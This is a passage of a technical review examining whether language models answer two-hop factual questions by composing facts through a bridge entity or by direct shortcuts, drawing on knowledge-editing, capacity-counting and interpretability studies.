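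The counts show only that a model had the opportunity to learn a shortcut. To find out whether GPT-J used one, Ju and colleagues compared the neurons (individual units in the network) behind its answers:

1. Raise a neuron's activation in steps from zero to its normal value, and add up how strongly the probability of the correct answer responds.
2. Call the neuron crucial if the total exceeds a threshold, normally 0.2.
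3. Do this for the multi-hop question and for each of its one-hop questions.
4. Calculate the overlap, O = |N₁ ∩ Nₘ| / |N₁|, where N₁ is the set of crucial neurons for the one-hop questions and Nₘ is the set for the multi-hop question.

Ju and colleagues reasoned that a model that combines separate facts should reuse the neurons it uses to recall each one, so low overlap suggests a shortcut. When the prompt's examples gave answers without reasoning, overlap was 3.41% for chains whose first entity and answer co-occurred at most ten times and 2.89% for the others. With a chain of thought, the figures were 3.61% and 3.46%. They conclude that frequent pairs have stronger shortcuts and that models rely on shortcuts less when prompted to reason in steps.

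These differences are small, and even the chains with few or no co-occurrences had very little overlap. The comparison with chain of thought is also hard to interpret because writing out the bridge entity leaves something close to a one-hop question, so the neurons would probably overlap more even if the model had never used a shortcut. The result also depends somewhat on the threshold. At 0.1, chain of thought slightly reduced the overlap for infrequent pairs.

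### Editing one fact

Knowledge editing, which changes a fact stored in a model's weights, gives a clearer test because it can make the shortcut and composition lead to different answers. Suppose someone changes Johansson's birth year from 1984 to 1992:

- Before the edit, r1(Johansson) = 1984 and r2(1984) = United States.
- After the edit, r1(Johansson) = 1992 and r2(1992) = Spain.
- A direct link from Johansson to the United States is a separate association, so the edit can leave it unchanged.

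The model may then correctly give 1992 as her birth year but still answer "United States" to the Olympic question.

Ju and colleagues edited GPT-J and LLaMA-2 7B with three methods. ROME calculates a change to the weights in one layer, MEMIT spreads its changes over several, and MEND trains a small network to produce them. The researchers asked each multi-hop question in three wordings. The ranges below cover all six combinations of model and method:

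| Result | Share of edited cases |
|---|---|
| The new multi-hop answer, at least once | 9–23% |
| At least one one-hop answer still wrong | 25–44% |
| One-hop answers right, but the old multi-hop answer at least once | 15–24% |
| One-hop answers right, but another wrong multi-hop answer at least once | 39–58% |

The categories overlap because a model can respond differently to each wording.

Ju and colleagues count the old answers as shortcuts and attribute about 20% of failures to them. The percentages are actually shares of all edited cases, but the share of failed cases is similar because at least 86% of cases failed on at least one wording. Only 9–12% of cases produced the old answer in all three wordings. These cases had higher average co-occurrence counts, as expected if shortcuts were responsible.

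Most failures therefore had other causes. In many cases the one-hop edit had not worked. Ju and colleagues suggest that the other wrong answers came from weak reasoning or from errors that the editing introduced.

### Why an edit may not reach the second hop

Later studies attribute many of these other failures to where in the network an edit takes effect. According to *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024), a model answering a one-hop question retrieves the fact in shallow layers, while processing the subject's name. If the same fact is the second hop of a longer question, the model retrieves it in deeper layers, at the end of the question. Methods such as ROME change only the shallow layers, so an edit works much better when the changed fact comes first in the chain.

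Shi (2026) found in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* that fine-tuned models answered 81–89% of two-hop questions correctly when the new fact was the second hop, but only about 30% when it was the first. When the new fact is second, its object is the final answer, so the model only has to repeat what it was trained to write.

*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) attributes ROME's failures partly to the model reaching the bridge entity too late and partly to overfitting and poor generalisation. Repeating the edit in several layers raised two-hop accuracy by 15.5 percentage points, nearly doubling it.

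Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, report a particularly wide gap between recalling an edited fact and using it. After ROME edits, LLaMA 3 8B answered 86.8% of the one-hop questions correctly but only 17.6% of the multi-hop ones. Their own method, which trains the model on extra tasks that require the new fact, raised multi-hop accuracy to 57.3%.

But a model can get credit on the standard test by repeating the edit. *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) identified 1,852 cases in MQuAKE-CF-3K where an edited fact's object is also the final answer. Ju and colleagues used this dataset, so even their low success rates may overstate how often the models composed facts. When Shi tested CaKE only on questions whose answer was not the newly written object, it scored 27–34%, about the same as ordinary fine-tuning.

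### Old answers that still pass through the bridge

Shi's results also cast doubt on how Ju and colleagues identify shortcuts. Ju and colleagues assume that a model skipped the bridge entity if it gives the new one-hop answer but the old multi-hop answer. But the model could have combined the facts using the old bridge entity. In the Johansson example, the model would give 1992 when asked for her birth year, but still use 1984 internally when answering the Olympic question.

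Shi examined this in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. After fine-tuning on a new fact, the model's internal state at the bridge was closer to the new entity than to the old one in only 38% of questions. Shi then replaced that state with the unedited model's state when it reads the new entity's name. Accuracy rose from 21–28%, depending on the training method, to 54–55%. If the answers had depended only on a direct link from the head entity, changing the state at the bridge should have made no difference.

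A similar problem can occur when the edit changes the second hop. One case in MQuAKE-CF-3K changes the citizenship of Jack Dorsey, Twitter's chief executive in the dataset, from the United States to Latvia. A model could correctly identify Dorsey from Twitter but then retrieve "United States" from deeper layers that the edit did not change. A relation-answer shortcut could also produce the old answer.

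The 20% figure is therefore better treated as a rough upper limit on head-answer shortcuts than as a measurement of them. We can't tell from Shi's experiments how far below 20% the true share is, because they used newer models and different editing methods.

### Erasing the neurons behind a shortcut

Ju and colleagues also tried to remove the shortcuts. For chains whose ends co-occurred more than ten times, they found the neurons that were crucial for all three wordings of the multi-hop question and set them to zero. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the edited model produced the old or the new answer at least once:

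| Model and editing method | Old answer, before → after erasing | New answer, before → after erasing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEND | 25.8 → 25.4 | 29.2 → 29.6 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 18.8 → 17.5 | 13.7 → 15.8 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 25.9 → 22.1 | 12.5 → 14.1 |
| LLaMA-2, MEND | 31.1 → 21.5 | 25.0 → 23.8 |
| LLaMA-2, ROME | 32.1 → 25.4 | 17.7 → 19.2 |
| LLaMA-2, MEMIT | 29.3 → 22.1 | 17.5 → 20.1 |

Erasing the neurons made LLaMA-2 much less likely to give the old answer. It made the new answer only slightly more likely, except with MEND, where it became slightly less likely. The share of cases in which the model gave the new answer for all three wordings fell in five of the six combinations.

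These results are weak evidence that the neurons encoded a shortcut. Ju and colleagues chose neurons that raised the probability of the original answer, so erasing them should make that answer less likely whether the model reached it directly or through the intermediate entity. A useful comparison would have been to erase neurons chosen the same way for pairs that rarely co-occur.

### Popularity as an alternative explanation

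The case for shortcuts relies heavily on co-occurrence counts, but entities that often appear together also tend to be well known. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2023) reports that language models know popular facts better than obscure ones, and that scaling them up mainly improves their memory for the popular ones. A model may therefore do better on frequent pairs because it knows the one-hop facts, even if it never takes a shortcut.

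Suppose a model never uses a shortcut. It knows each one-hop fact with probability 0.9 in popular chains and 0.5 in obscure ones, and when it knows both facts, it composes them correctly half the time. Its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 40.5% on popular chains and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% on obscure ones. Accuracy is higher on the popular chains, where the first entity and the answer co-occur more often, even though the model used the bridge entity for every correct answer.

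Testing only chains where the model can recall both facts removes the difference in this example, but may not do so in practice. A model can answer two one-hop questions correctly and still retrieve one bridge entity earlier or more strongly than another. Yao and colleagues found that when models could recall both facts but consistently failed to combine them, the bridge entity was usually undetectable at the point where the second hop required it. This might happen less often with familiar facts.

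A page that mentions both Fanta and Atlanta probably mentions the Coca-Cola Company too. A model could learn the direct link and both one-hop facts from that page, so researchers can't tell from the number of such pages whether the model uses a shortcut or combines the two facts.

The editing results of Ju and colleagues show signs of this confound. On chains with more than ten co-occurrences, the edited models gave more old answers than on the full dataset, but also more correct new ones. After editing with ROME, for example, GPT-J gave at least one correct new answer in 13.7% of cases for these chains, compared with 8.9% overall. Shortcuts could explain the additional old answers but not the additional correct ones, which better knowledge of the one-hop facts could help explain.

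Elazar and colleagues compare two possible objects for the same subject, which avoids part of the difficulty by keeping the subject's popularity constant. For two-hop questions, researchers could compare chains with similar e1–e2 and e2–e3 counts but different e1–e3 counts. They would also need to check that the model recalls the one-hop facts equally well in both groups. If accuracy still rose with the e1–e3 count, better knowledge of the separate facts would be a much less likely explanation. Test designers can also exclude e1–e3 pairs that appear together, as the SOCRATES test set does.

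## When is a direct link cheaper to learn than composition?

A model that has read about Scarlett Johansson, 1984 and the United States could learn to go straight from the first to the last, or it could learn to go through the year. Training tends to favour whichever is cheaper, but a solution can be cheaper because

- it needs fewer bits of stored information;
- it reduces the training loss sooner;
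- it needs smaller weights.

These criteria can favour different solutions. Composition can require far less capacity than a list of memorised answers, yet a model can still learn the list instead because the list starts to reduce the loss earlier. The solution with the smallest weights can also include a direct link between two entities that never appeared together in training.

### Counting the bits

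*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) compares ways for a model to answer questions such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" Suppose there are N people, each with R relations (mother, boss, best friend and so on) that each lead to one other person. There are then NR one-hop facts and NR² two-hop questions, since a two-hop question combines a person with two relations. If the relations are random, recording one answer takes log₂ N bits, or about 10 bits for 1,000 people, because the answer could be any of the N people.

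| What the model stores | Bits | With N = 1,000 and R = 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Every two-hop answer separately | N R² log₂ N | 2.88 million |
| Every one-hop fact twice | 2 N R log₂ N | 339,000 |
| Every one-hop fact once, in a store that serves both hops | N R log₂ N | 169,000 |

The list of answers is a pure head-answer shortcut. It has separate entries for "Bob, mother, boss" and "Bob, mother, best friend", and the model never identifies Bob's mother. The other two options are forms of composition.

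The list is R/2 times as large as two copies of the facts, so composition saves space whenever each person has more than two relations. The saving grows quickly with the number of hops. For three-hop questions about the same 1,000 people, the list would take 49 million bits, while three copies of the facts would take only 508,000.

These counts leave out the weights that process the question and pass the bridge entity to the second lookup. Johnston and colleagues ignore these weights because their number doesn't grow with the number of people, but it may still be large. The models in *Physics of Language Models* didn't have to store any facts, because the facts were in the prompt, yet most of them could not compose them. The result was the same with other prompt wordings, answer formats and subjects.

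### Why a model may need two copies

Suppose a transformer stores everyone's relations in layer 5. To find the boss of Bob's mother, the model first looks up Bob's mother there and gets Ann. Ann's boss is also stored in layer 5, but the computation has moved on to layer 6 and can't go back, so the model needs another copy of Ann's facts in a later layer.

In Johnston and colleagues' data, anyone can be somebody's mother or boss, so the model may need any fact for either hop and has to store every fact twice. Other questions don't require this duplication. For the Olympic question, Johansson's birth year is useful only in the first hop and the host of the 1984 Games only in the second, so a model could store birth years once, in its lower layers, and host countries once, in its upper layers.

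Chain of thought also removes the need for a second copy, because once the model has written Ann's name, it can look up her boss in the same store. When Johnston and colleagues let their models write out the bridge entity, the models learned more than they could have held with two copies of every fact.

A looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times, could in principle use one store of facts for both hops without writing out any intermediate steps. Looping doesn't let a model hold more facts per parameter, according to research cited in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026), so any saving in parameters has to come from not storing the facts twice. But a looped model doesn't automatically learn to reuse its store. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026), looped models trained on two or four two-hop sentences per one-hop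 fact still could not answer two-hop questions about entities missing from those sentences.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, reached a similar trade-off mathematically. They describe two ways to build a transformer that answers k-hop questions without a chain of thought:

- Each of its k layers contains a lookup table of all NR facts. This is composition with k copies.
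- Each entity's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, already contains the answers to all Rᵏ questions that start from it. The layers only have to select the right one.

With 17 relations, the second design must store 289 two-hop answers or 4,913 three-hop answers in every embedding. Johansson's embedding would contain her birth year and, separately, the country that hosted the Olympics that year. If the model can write out its steps, a single layer is enough, and the embedding needs little more than the entity's own R facts.

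Ravfogel and colleagues also found that small transformers learn to store an entity's one-hop facts in its embedding. When the researchers wrote new facts into the embeddings and left the rest of the network unchanged, the network could often pick out the right fact without more training.

It isn't proven that a transformer needs two copies of the facts. Johnston and colleagues say only that they believe it can't reuse a single store. Ravfogel and colleagues prove a minimum size, but when embeddings are small, that minimum is only about the size of one copy.

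### When a list of answers takes less room

The counts so far assume that the model needs every possible two-hop answer. Johnston and colleagues don't work out what happens when it needs only some of them, but a break-even point follows from their formulas. Suppose the model has to store all the one-hop facts anyway, and also needs Q two-hop answers:

- Listing the answers adds Q log₂ N bits.
- A second copy of all the facts adds N R log₂ N bits.

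The list takes less space if Q < NR, that is, if there are fewer two-hop answers to store than one-hop facts. With 1,000 people and 17 relations, the list and the second copy are the same size at 17,000 answers, enough to cover one in 17 of the 289,000 possible questions. Listing 2,000 answers takes about 20,000 bits, compared with 169,000 for the second copy.

Even below the break-even point, the list may not take less storage, because the model could copy only the facts it needs for second hops. Everyone born in 1984 shares the same Olympic host, so one copied fact could replace thousands of entries in the list. The list has the greatest advantage when almost every question goes through a different bridge entity, because the model would then have to copy about as many facts as the list has entries and also learn how to compose them. If both hops could use the same stored facts, composition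 would need no extra facts, and the list could never take less storage.

Ordinary text probably contains far too few combinations on most subjects for composition to be easier to learn than direct links. Encyclopedias give the birth years of many people but hardly ever mention who hosted the Olympics in those years. Training rewards a model only for predicting what the text contains, so the model can easily memorise the few combinations that appear and gains little from learning to handle the rest. It will therefore probably learn direct links for pairs that writers often mention together, but no reliable method for other pairs.

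A relation-answer shortcut needs even less space because it stores only one default answer for each final relation. This takes R log₂ N bits, or about 170 in this example. The defaults are useless on Johnston and colleagues' data because the answers are random, but they do much better on real questions, where some answers are far more common than others.

### Which solution did the models learn?

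Johnston and colleagues trained small transformers on invented profiles of 1,000 to 250,000 people. Each person had 17 relations to other people and four properties, such as an employer or a city of birth, that could only be the final answer. The relations were random and independent (even "child" was not the reverse of "parent"), so the models had no pattern to exploit. Training included every one-hop fact and ten two-hop questions for each one-hop question.

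To find out how the models stored the facts, the researchers estimated how much information each one had learned:

1. Assume a method, such as storing every fact twice, and count the bits it needs for perfect answers.
2. Subtract the bits that correspond to the model's remaining errors.
3. Compare the result with the model's capacity, which earlier research had put at about two bits per parameter.

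The hypothesis that models store every fact twice fit the results much better than either alternative, but the fit was rough. On one-hop questions alone, the models in these experiments reached about 1.6 bits per parameter instead of 2, and results from deeper models were less consistent.

Held-out questions gave clearer evidence. Johnston and colleagues removed selected two-hop questions from training in seven different ways, but always kept the one-hop facts. In one test, they removed complete questions whose two hops both still appeared in other two-hop questions. In the other six, they removed every two-hop question containing a particular head entity, first relation, bridge entity, final relation, first-hop fact or second-hop fact. The methods predict different results:

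| Missing from two-hop training | List of answers | Facts stored twice | One reusable store | Result without chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the complete question | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeded |
| One of its parts | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Failed in all six tests |

In the Olympic example, a model trained on some two-hop questions that begin with Johansson's birth year, and others that end with the host of the 1984 Games, can answer a question that combines the two for the first time. But it fails if its training included the 1984 host only as a one-hop fact, apparently because learning a fact on its own doesn't make it available to the second hop.

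This matches the results of Zhang, Wang and colleagues. *How Do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* also reports that success on the second hop depends on whether the model saw particular combinations in its training questions.

Results were less consistent with chain of thought. The models always handled missing second-hop facts but never missing head entities, and their results on the other tests varied between training runs. A model with a single reusable store of facts should have passed all seven tests. Johnston and colleagues suspect that the models had also learned which names tend to appear in which positions, and so were less likely to write a name in an unfamiliar position.

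The models may also have used more than one method. Larger models usually had a wider performance gap between trained and held-out questions, and the researchers suggest that these models used some of their capacity to memorise answers as well as to compose facts. The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict specific information from a model's internal state, to detect the bridge entity. The probes detected it no more easily in models that seemed to compose than in models that seemed to memorise.

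### How small models get trapped

The bit counts compare finished solutions, whereas training changes the weights in small steps, each in whatever direction reduces the loss at that moment.

Johnston and colleagues showed how this can go wrong by reducing the number of relations from 17 to 4, while keeping ten two-hop questions for every one-hop question. The loss is an average over the training questions, so the mix determines how much each answer is worth. Let A be the number of things a model can be asked about a person, including both relations and properties:

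- The NA one-hop answers share one part of the training, so each has a weight of 1/(NA).
- The NRA two-hop answers share ten parts, so each has a weight of 10/(NRA).
- One two-hop answer therefore counts 10/R times as much as one one-hop answer.

With 4 relations, a model with room for one more answer gains 2.5 times as much by memorising a two-hop answer as by learning a one-hop fact. With 17 relations, it gains about 0.6 times as much.

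The small models trained with four relations never learned to compose. They did little better than guessing on one-hop questions, failed every held-out test, and seemed to have stored about as much information as a list of separate answers. Composition would have needed only half as many bits as the full list, so the models could have answered far more questions with the same capacity.

The researchers' explanation is that the models fell into a trap:

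1. Memorising a two-hop answer reduces the loss immediately. Learning that Ann is Bob's mother does nothing for two-hop questions until the model also knows Ann's facts and can look them up in its upper layers.
2. The model therefore memorises two-hop answers until it has no capacity left.
3. To start composing, it would first have to learn the one-hop facts, which means overwriting some of the memorised answers.
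4. Overwriting them makes the loss worse before composition can make it better, so training stays where it is.

This fits the results, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause, because going from 17 relations to 4 also shrinks the advantage of composition. With 17 relations, the full list is 8.5 times as large as two copies of the facts, but with 4 it is only twice as large. A cleaner test would keep four relations and use about 2.4 two-hop questions per one-hop question, which would bring the weight of a two-hop answer back to 0.6 without changing the bit counts.

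It's also unclear how far the trap extends beyond these models, which had between 250,000 and 15 million parameters and learned from fixed-wording questions about random people. Real facts have regularities that make them easier to store, and Johnston and colleagues don't know whether large language models hit hard capacity limits on this kind of task. A model with spare capacity could memorise many answers and still learn the one-hop facts. Frequent two-hop examples may then help, as they do for the looped models in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*.

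### Why small weights might favour composition

Many training methods include weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. Even without it, training some simple networks tends towards the smallest weights that still separate right answers from wrong ones by a fixed margin. A solution that needs smaller weights therefore has an advantage over another that fits the training data equally well.

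This should work against memorisation. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) compared networks that had memorised their training examples with networks that had learned a general rule. As the number of examples grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to stay equally confident in their answers, but the networks that had learned the rule did not.

Even with many two-hop questions, a model may not learn composition. Some solutions can handle new questions without using the bridge entity, and a preference for small weights can favour those solutions too.

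### The identity bridge

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Identity Bridge*, trained models on one-hop facts and then tested them on two-hop questions, with no two-hop examples in training. The models failed. The researchers then added what they call an identity bridge, a set of trivial examples in which the model sees a bridge entity and has to repeat it. For the Olympic question, the training data would consist of:

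- Johansson, year of birth → 1984;
- 1984, host country → United States;
- 1984 → 1984.

With the third kind of example included, the models could answer two-hop questions. Lin and colleagues argue that the models usually don't go through 1984 to connect Johansson to the United States, even though the two never appear in the same example.

They explain why with a model simple enough to analyse completely. It has a table of scores, W, with a row for each word that can appear in a question and a column for each possible answer. It adds up the rows for the words in the question and gives the answer with the highest total:

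score("United States") = W(Johansson, United States) + W(year of birth, United States) + W(host country, United States)

The two relation rows add the same amounts whoever the question is about. They can make countries more likely than years, but only Johansson's own row can make the right country more likely than the others. The model also has no second step in which it could look up 1984, so if it answers correctly for every person, it must be using direct links from head entities to answers.

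Training never sets the score that links Johansson to the United States, so the question is why it ends up in the right place. The argument goes as follows:

1. The model doesn't store W directly. It stores two matrices, E and P, and multiplies them to get W.
2. Training favours small values in both, as measured by ½(‖E‖² + ‖P‖²), where ‖E‖² is the sum of the squared entries of E.
3. For any given W, the smallest possible value of that quantity is the nuclear norm of W. A table of numbers can be broken down into separate patterns, each with a strength called a singular value, and the nuclear norm is the sum of those strengths.
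4. Rows that are multiples of each other share a pattern, which keeps the sum low. Training therefore tends to fill in the untrained scores so that related rows look alike.

A small example with one head entity, one bridge entity and one answer shows the effect. The numbers come from a construction in Lin and colleagues' proof, without the terms that become negligible when there are many entities:

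| Row | Score for 1984 | Score for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Johansson | 1 | x |
| 1984 | 2 | 1 |

The one-hop facts require scores of at least 1 for Johansson → 1984 and 1984 → United States. The identity example requires "1984" by itself to produce "1984" and not "United States", so the score for 1984 → 1984 has to be higher, at about 2. Training does not determine x.

If x is 0, the nuclear norm is √8, or about 2.83. If x is ½, the norm falls to its minimum of 2.5, because Johansson's row is then half of the row for 1984 and one pattern covers both. The table with the smallest norm therefore contains a positive link from Johansson to the United States.

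Without the identity example, training doesn't set the score for 1984 → 1984 either. Leaving both unknown scores at 0 gives a nuclear norm of 2, the lowest possible, so nothing pushes the model to create the link.

Lin and colleagues prove the general result for this simplified model with many entities and one relation for each hop, under a technical assumption about the solution. The model answers every unseen two-hop question correctly with identity examples and none correctly without them. They also trained a transformer with the GPT-2 architecture on the same data, and it was close to 100% accurate with identity examples.

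A model may therefore still learn to skip the bridge entity even if the head entity and the answer never appear together in training, so searching the training text for places where they do can't rule out a direct link. The identity examples needn't be artificial, since ordinary text often repeats names. Lin and colleagues asked several pretraining checkpoints of the language model OLMo 2 to repeat the names of bridge entities, and accuracy was consistently high.

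### The same effect with false associations

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, had already used the nuclear norm to explain a related shortcut. In their example, a model learns that some people who live in Paris speak French. It then learns only that Raul lives in Paris, and correctly infers that he speaks French. A network with one attention layer can make this inference, even though it looks like two hops, from Raul to Paris to French, and multi-hop reasoning normally needs at least two layers.

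They trained two versions of this network on 80 people in 20 groups of four. Everyone in a group shared a city and a language, but the training data gave the language of only one person per group. One version stored its table of scores as two matrices, like the model in *Identity Bridge*, and correctly inferred the other languages. The other version stored the table as a single matrix and could not infer any of them, even though both versions could represent exactly the same answers. With a single matrix, training minimises the sum of the squared scores, which is smallest when the untrained scores are 0.

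The effect doesn't depend on whether the association makes sense, so the links a model forms this way can be false. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on invented associations, such as people from a certain country all using a certain programming language. The models often extended these associations to new people. In 17 of the 20 combinations of model and association, the model ranked the answer implied by the association higher than a random ordering of the five answers of the right type would on average, though sometimes only slightly.

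### When one head entity has many answers

A direct link works well when each head entity has only one possible answer, but less well when the answer depends on the first relation. Suppose a model has to name the city where Bob's mother, father or boss was born. Direct links from Bob could make all three cities likely, but they can't distinguish his mother's birthplace from the other two. The row for "mother" doesn't help in the simplified model either, because it adds the same scores whether the question is about Bob or anyone else.

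Lin and colleagues varied this through C, the number of answers each head entity could have. A model that knows the C possible answers but can't choose between them should be right about 1/C of the time, or 50% for two answers and 11% for nine. As C rose from 1 to 9, accuracy fell for both GPT-2 and the simplified model, and the two curves stayed close together. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-2 was also relying on direct links, since raising C would not lower the accuracy of a model that found the bridge entity.

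Starting GPT-2 with unusually small weights made accuracy fall more slowly and stay above 1/C, and increasing the weight decay also improved accuracy. In these models, the internal state after "Bob, mother" moved closer to the state for the mother's own name, which didn't happen in the standard model. Small weights can therefore favour a direct link in one setting and something more like composition in another. Similar internal states don't prove that the model used the bridge entity, but direct links alone would not explain accuracy above 1/C.

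The simplified model failed on three-hop questions when it was trained only on one-hop facts and identity-bridge examples. It succeeded once training also included two-hop questions covering the first two hops and the last two. Those questions strengthened direct links across parts of the chain, which the model could then extend to the whole chain.

### Direct links in pretrained models

Lin and colleagues looked for the same effect in larger pretrained models. They fine-tuned the models on one-hop facts from TwoHopFact, the dataset that Yang and colleagues built from real two-hop questions, and tested them on questions whose bridge entities had not appeared in any two-hop training example. They also used prompts that left out the first relation. For a question about the city where a novel's author was born, the shortened prompt would be "the novel was born in the city of".

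After fine-tuning, the models gave the correct city a higher probability even with the shortened prompt. The increase was slight for questions the models still got wrong. Lin and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a direct link from the novel to the city, and report a similar pattern on MuSiQue.

The test doesn't rule out another explanation. A novel has no birthplace, so a capable model might guess that the prompt refers to the author, identify that person and then recall the city. Fine-tuning on one-hop facts would also make this process more likely to succeed. A more convincing test would use a prompt that makes sense without the missing relation.

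The identity bridge also has limits as an explanation for large models. Balesni and colleagues found that fine-tuned models failed completely at combining two invented facts from separate documents, even though such models can easily repeat a name. If this ability were enough to create direct links, the models should have answered at least some of the questions correctly. The links may be too weak when an entity has many relations, as the results for higher values of C suggest.

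Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) offer separate evidence in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* that pretrained models answer some kinds of two-hop question directly. They gave a small model, Llama 3 3B, various two-step tasks and looked for the intermediate result in its layers. When the model had to translate the opposite of an English word into Spanish, the opposite showed up clearly before the translation. But when it had to give the birth year of a film's director, it often answered correctly with no detectable trace of the director.

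They then tested whether a simple mathematical rule could take the model straight from the input to the answer. For each task, they used 100 examples to fit a mapping from the input's embedding to the vector that the model uses to produce the answer. Such a rule would be a very easy shortcut to learn, since it covers every film without needing a separate entry for each. The better the rule fitted a task, the weaker the trace of the intermediate result tended to be. Across the 12 tasks with enough usable examples, the quality of the fit accounted for about 65% of the variation in the strength of that trace (r² = 0.65), and the figures for other models were similar.

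A direct rule may work well for films because a film's era already narrows down when its director was born. The correlation doesn't prove that the model skipped the director because a simpler rule was available. A method that finds no trace of an entity may also have just failed to detect it.

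## Can we see inside a model whether it used the intermediate entity?

Khandelwal and Pavlick often found no trace of the director inside a model that correctly gave the director's birth year. How much we can conclude from that depends on what their method could have detected.

For each token, every layer of a transformer passes on a list of numbers called a hidden state. Researchers can read a hidden state, replace it, or trace how one part of the network influences another. Reading a hidden state can show that the model has information about the bridge entity, but researchers have to change something inside the model to find out whether the answer depends on that information.

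### What the tools can show

The simplest way to read a hidden state is the logit lens. At the top layer, a model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix that gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the scores determine what it writes next. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a hidden state from a lower layer. If "1984" scores highly after "the year Scarlett Johansson was born", the model has probably retrieved the year. But a lower layer may hold the year in a form that the matrix doesn't pick up, so a low score is weak evidence that the year is missing.

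Another method, Patchscopes, gets the model to describe the hidden state in words. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, used a prompt that briefly describes Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung and ends with an "x". They replaced the hidden state of the "x" with the one they wanted to read, and the model continued with a name and a description. This can reveal entities that the logit lens misses in lower layers. But the model keeps computing after the replacement. If the hidden state contains only "Johansson" and "year of birth", the remaining layers might work out 1984 from them, and it would look as if the hidden state had already contained the year.

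In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two prompts and copies a hidden state from one run into the other. Suppose the researcher copies a state from the Olympic question about Neymar, who was born in 1992, into the question about Johansson. If the answer changes from "United States" to "Spain", the state probably carried the year. If it changes to "Brazil", the state probably carried Neymar's identity, and the model used a head-answer shortcut. Patching gives causal evidence, but a single hidden state can carry several pieces of information at once.

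Attribution graphs cover more of the network. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) train a second set of units to reproduce the output of the model's neurons. Only a few of these units, called features, are active at a time, and many respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas. The graph shows how strongly each active feature raises or lowers the activity of other features and the score of the final answer. Because the graph describes a substitute network, which could reach the same answer by a different route, the researchers check it by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

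### Testing each hop separately

Yang and colleagues used the logit lens to study how often Meta's LLaMA 2 models carried out each hop on the 45,595 questions in TwoHopFact, regardless of whether the final answer was right.

The recall score for the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" is the log probability that the logit lens gives the first token of Stevie Wonder's name at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'". Yang and colleagues compared this score with the score for an altered prompt, in which they either changed the song to "Thriller" or kept the song and changed "the singer" to "a plagiarist". They counted the first hop as successful if the original prompt gave the higher score. A model that merely associates Stevie Wonder with the song could pass the "Thriller" comparison, but that association alone wouldn't help it pass the "plagiarist" comparison.

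The second-hop test asks whether stronger recall of Stevie Wonder changes the answer in the right way:

1. Calculate the small change to the hidden state x that raises the recall score R fastest. The new state is x + α∇R(x), where α is the size of the change.
2. Compare the model's next-word probabilities for the two-hop prompt, p, with those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", q. The measure of similarity is −½[H(p, q) + H(q, p)], where H is cross-entropy, which is low when one set of probabilities predicts the other well.
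3. Count the hop as successful if a tiny increase in α makes p and q more similar.

A model that did neither hop would pass each test about half the time. The table gives the percentage of questions that passed at whichever layer did best:

| | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, compared with another head entity | 71 | 72 | 78 |
| First hop, compared with another relation | 63 | 64 | 76 |
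| Second hop | 64 | 65 | 61 |

The first hop became more common as the models grew, but the second did not. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a basic limit of the architecture or of pretraining. It could also reflect the test, because if a large model already recalls Stevie Wonder strongly, pushing it to recall him more may not help. These models date from 2023, so the trend may not hold for current ones.

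The 71% for the smallest model came from its top layer. No layer comes after it, so recall there can't contribute to the second hop.

For the 7B model, both hops succeeded on 46% of questions in the head-entity comparison and 38% in the relation comparison, against 25% expected by chance. Multiplying the two hops' separate success rates gives almost the same figures, 45% and 40%. So questions that passed one test were apparently not much more likely to pass the other, which is surprising if the two hops belong to one process. This is only a rough check, because the separate success rates peak at different layers.

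Results vary widely around these averages across the 52 types of question. For questions about the president of the country with a given national anthem, the first-hop result in the head-entity comparison was 92% to 100%, and the second-hop result was 82% to 89%. The 70B model showed strong evidence of both hops on up to 12 types (23%). Yang and colleagues' threshold for passing both tests was 64% (0.8 × 0.8), although they describe the two-hop route as used in more than 80% of such prompts.

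### Where the bridge entity appears

Biran and colleagues looked for the layer at which each entity first becomes readable. They built 82,020 prompts, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. For each of six models, they removed the 10–14% of prompts that the model could complete without the head entity ("The spouse of the performer is") or without the first relation ("The spouse of Imagine is").

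They used Patchscopes to look for Lennon at the last token of "Imagine" and for Ono at the last token of the whole prompt. When the models answered correctly, bridge entities such as Lennon appeared in earlier layers on average than answers such as Ono in all six models. In LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32 layers, bridge entities first appeared at layer 8.9 on average and answers at layer 13.5. We would expect this order if the models composed the facts.

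They also examined prompts that a model got wrong even though it knew both one-hop facts. The last column gives the share of these wrong answers that the researchers could correct with a method called back-patching, with a range because they tried it at two tokens:

| Model | Bridge readable (right / wrong answers) | First readable layer (right / wrong answers) | Corrected by back-patching |
|---|---|---|---|
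| LLaMA 2 7B | 56% / 41% | 8.9 / 9.1 | 41–42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 49% / 48% | 7.7 / 7.4 | 32–36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 46% / 46% | 8.9 / 11.9 | 39–47% |
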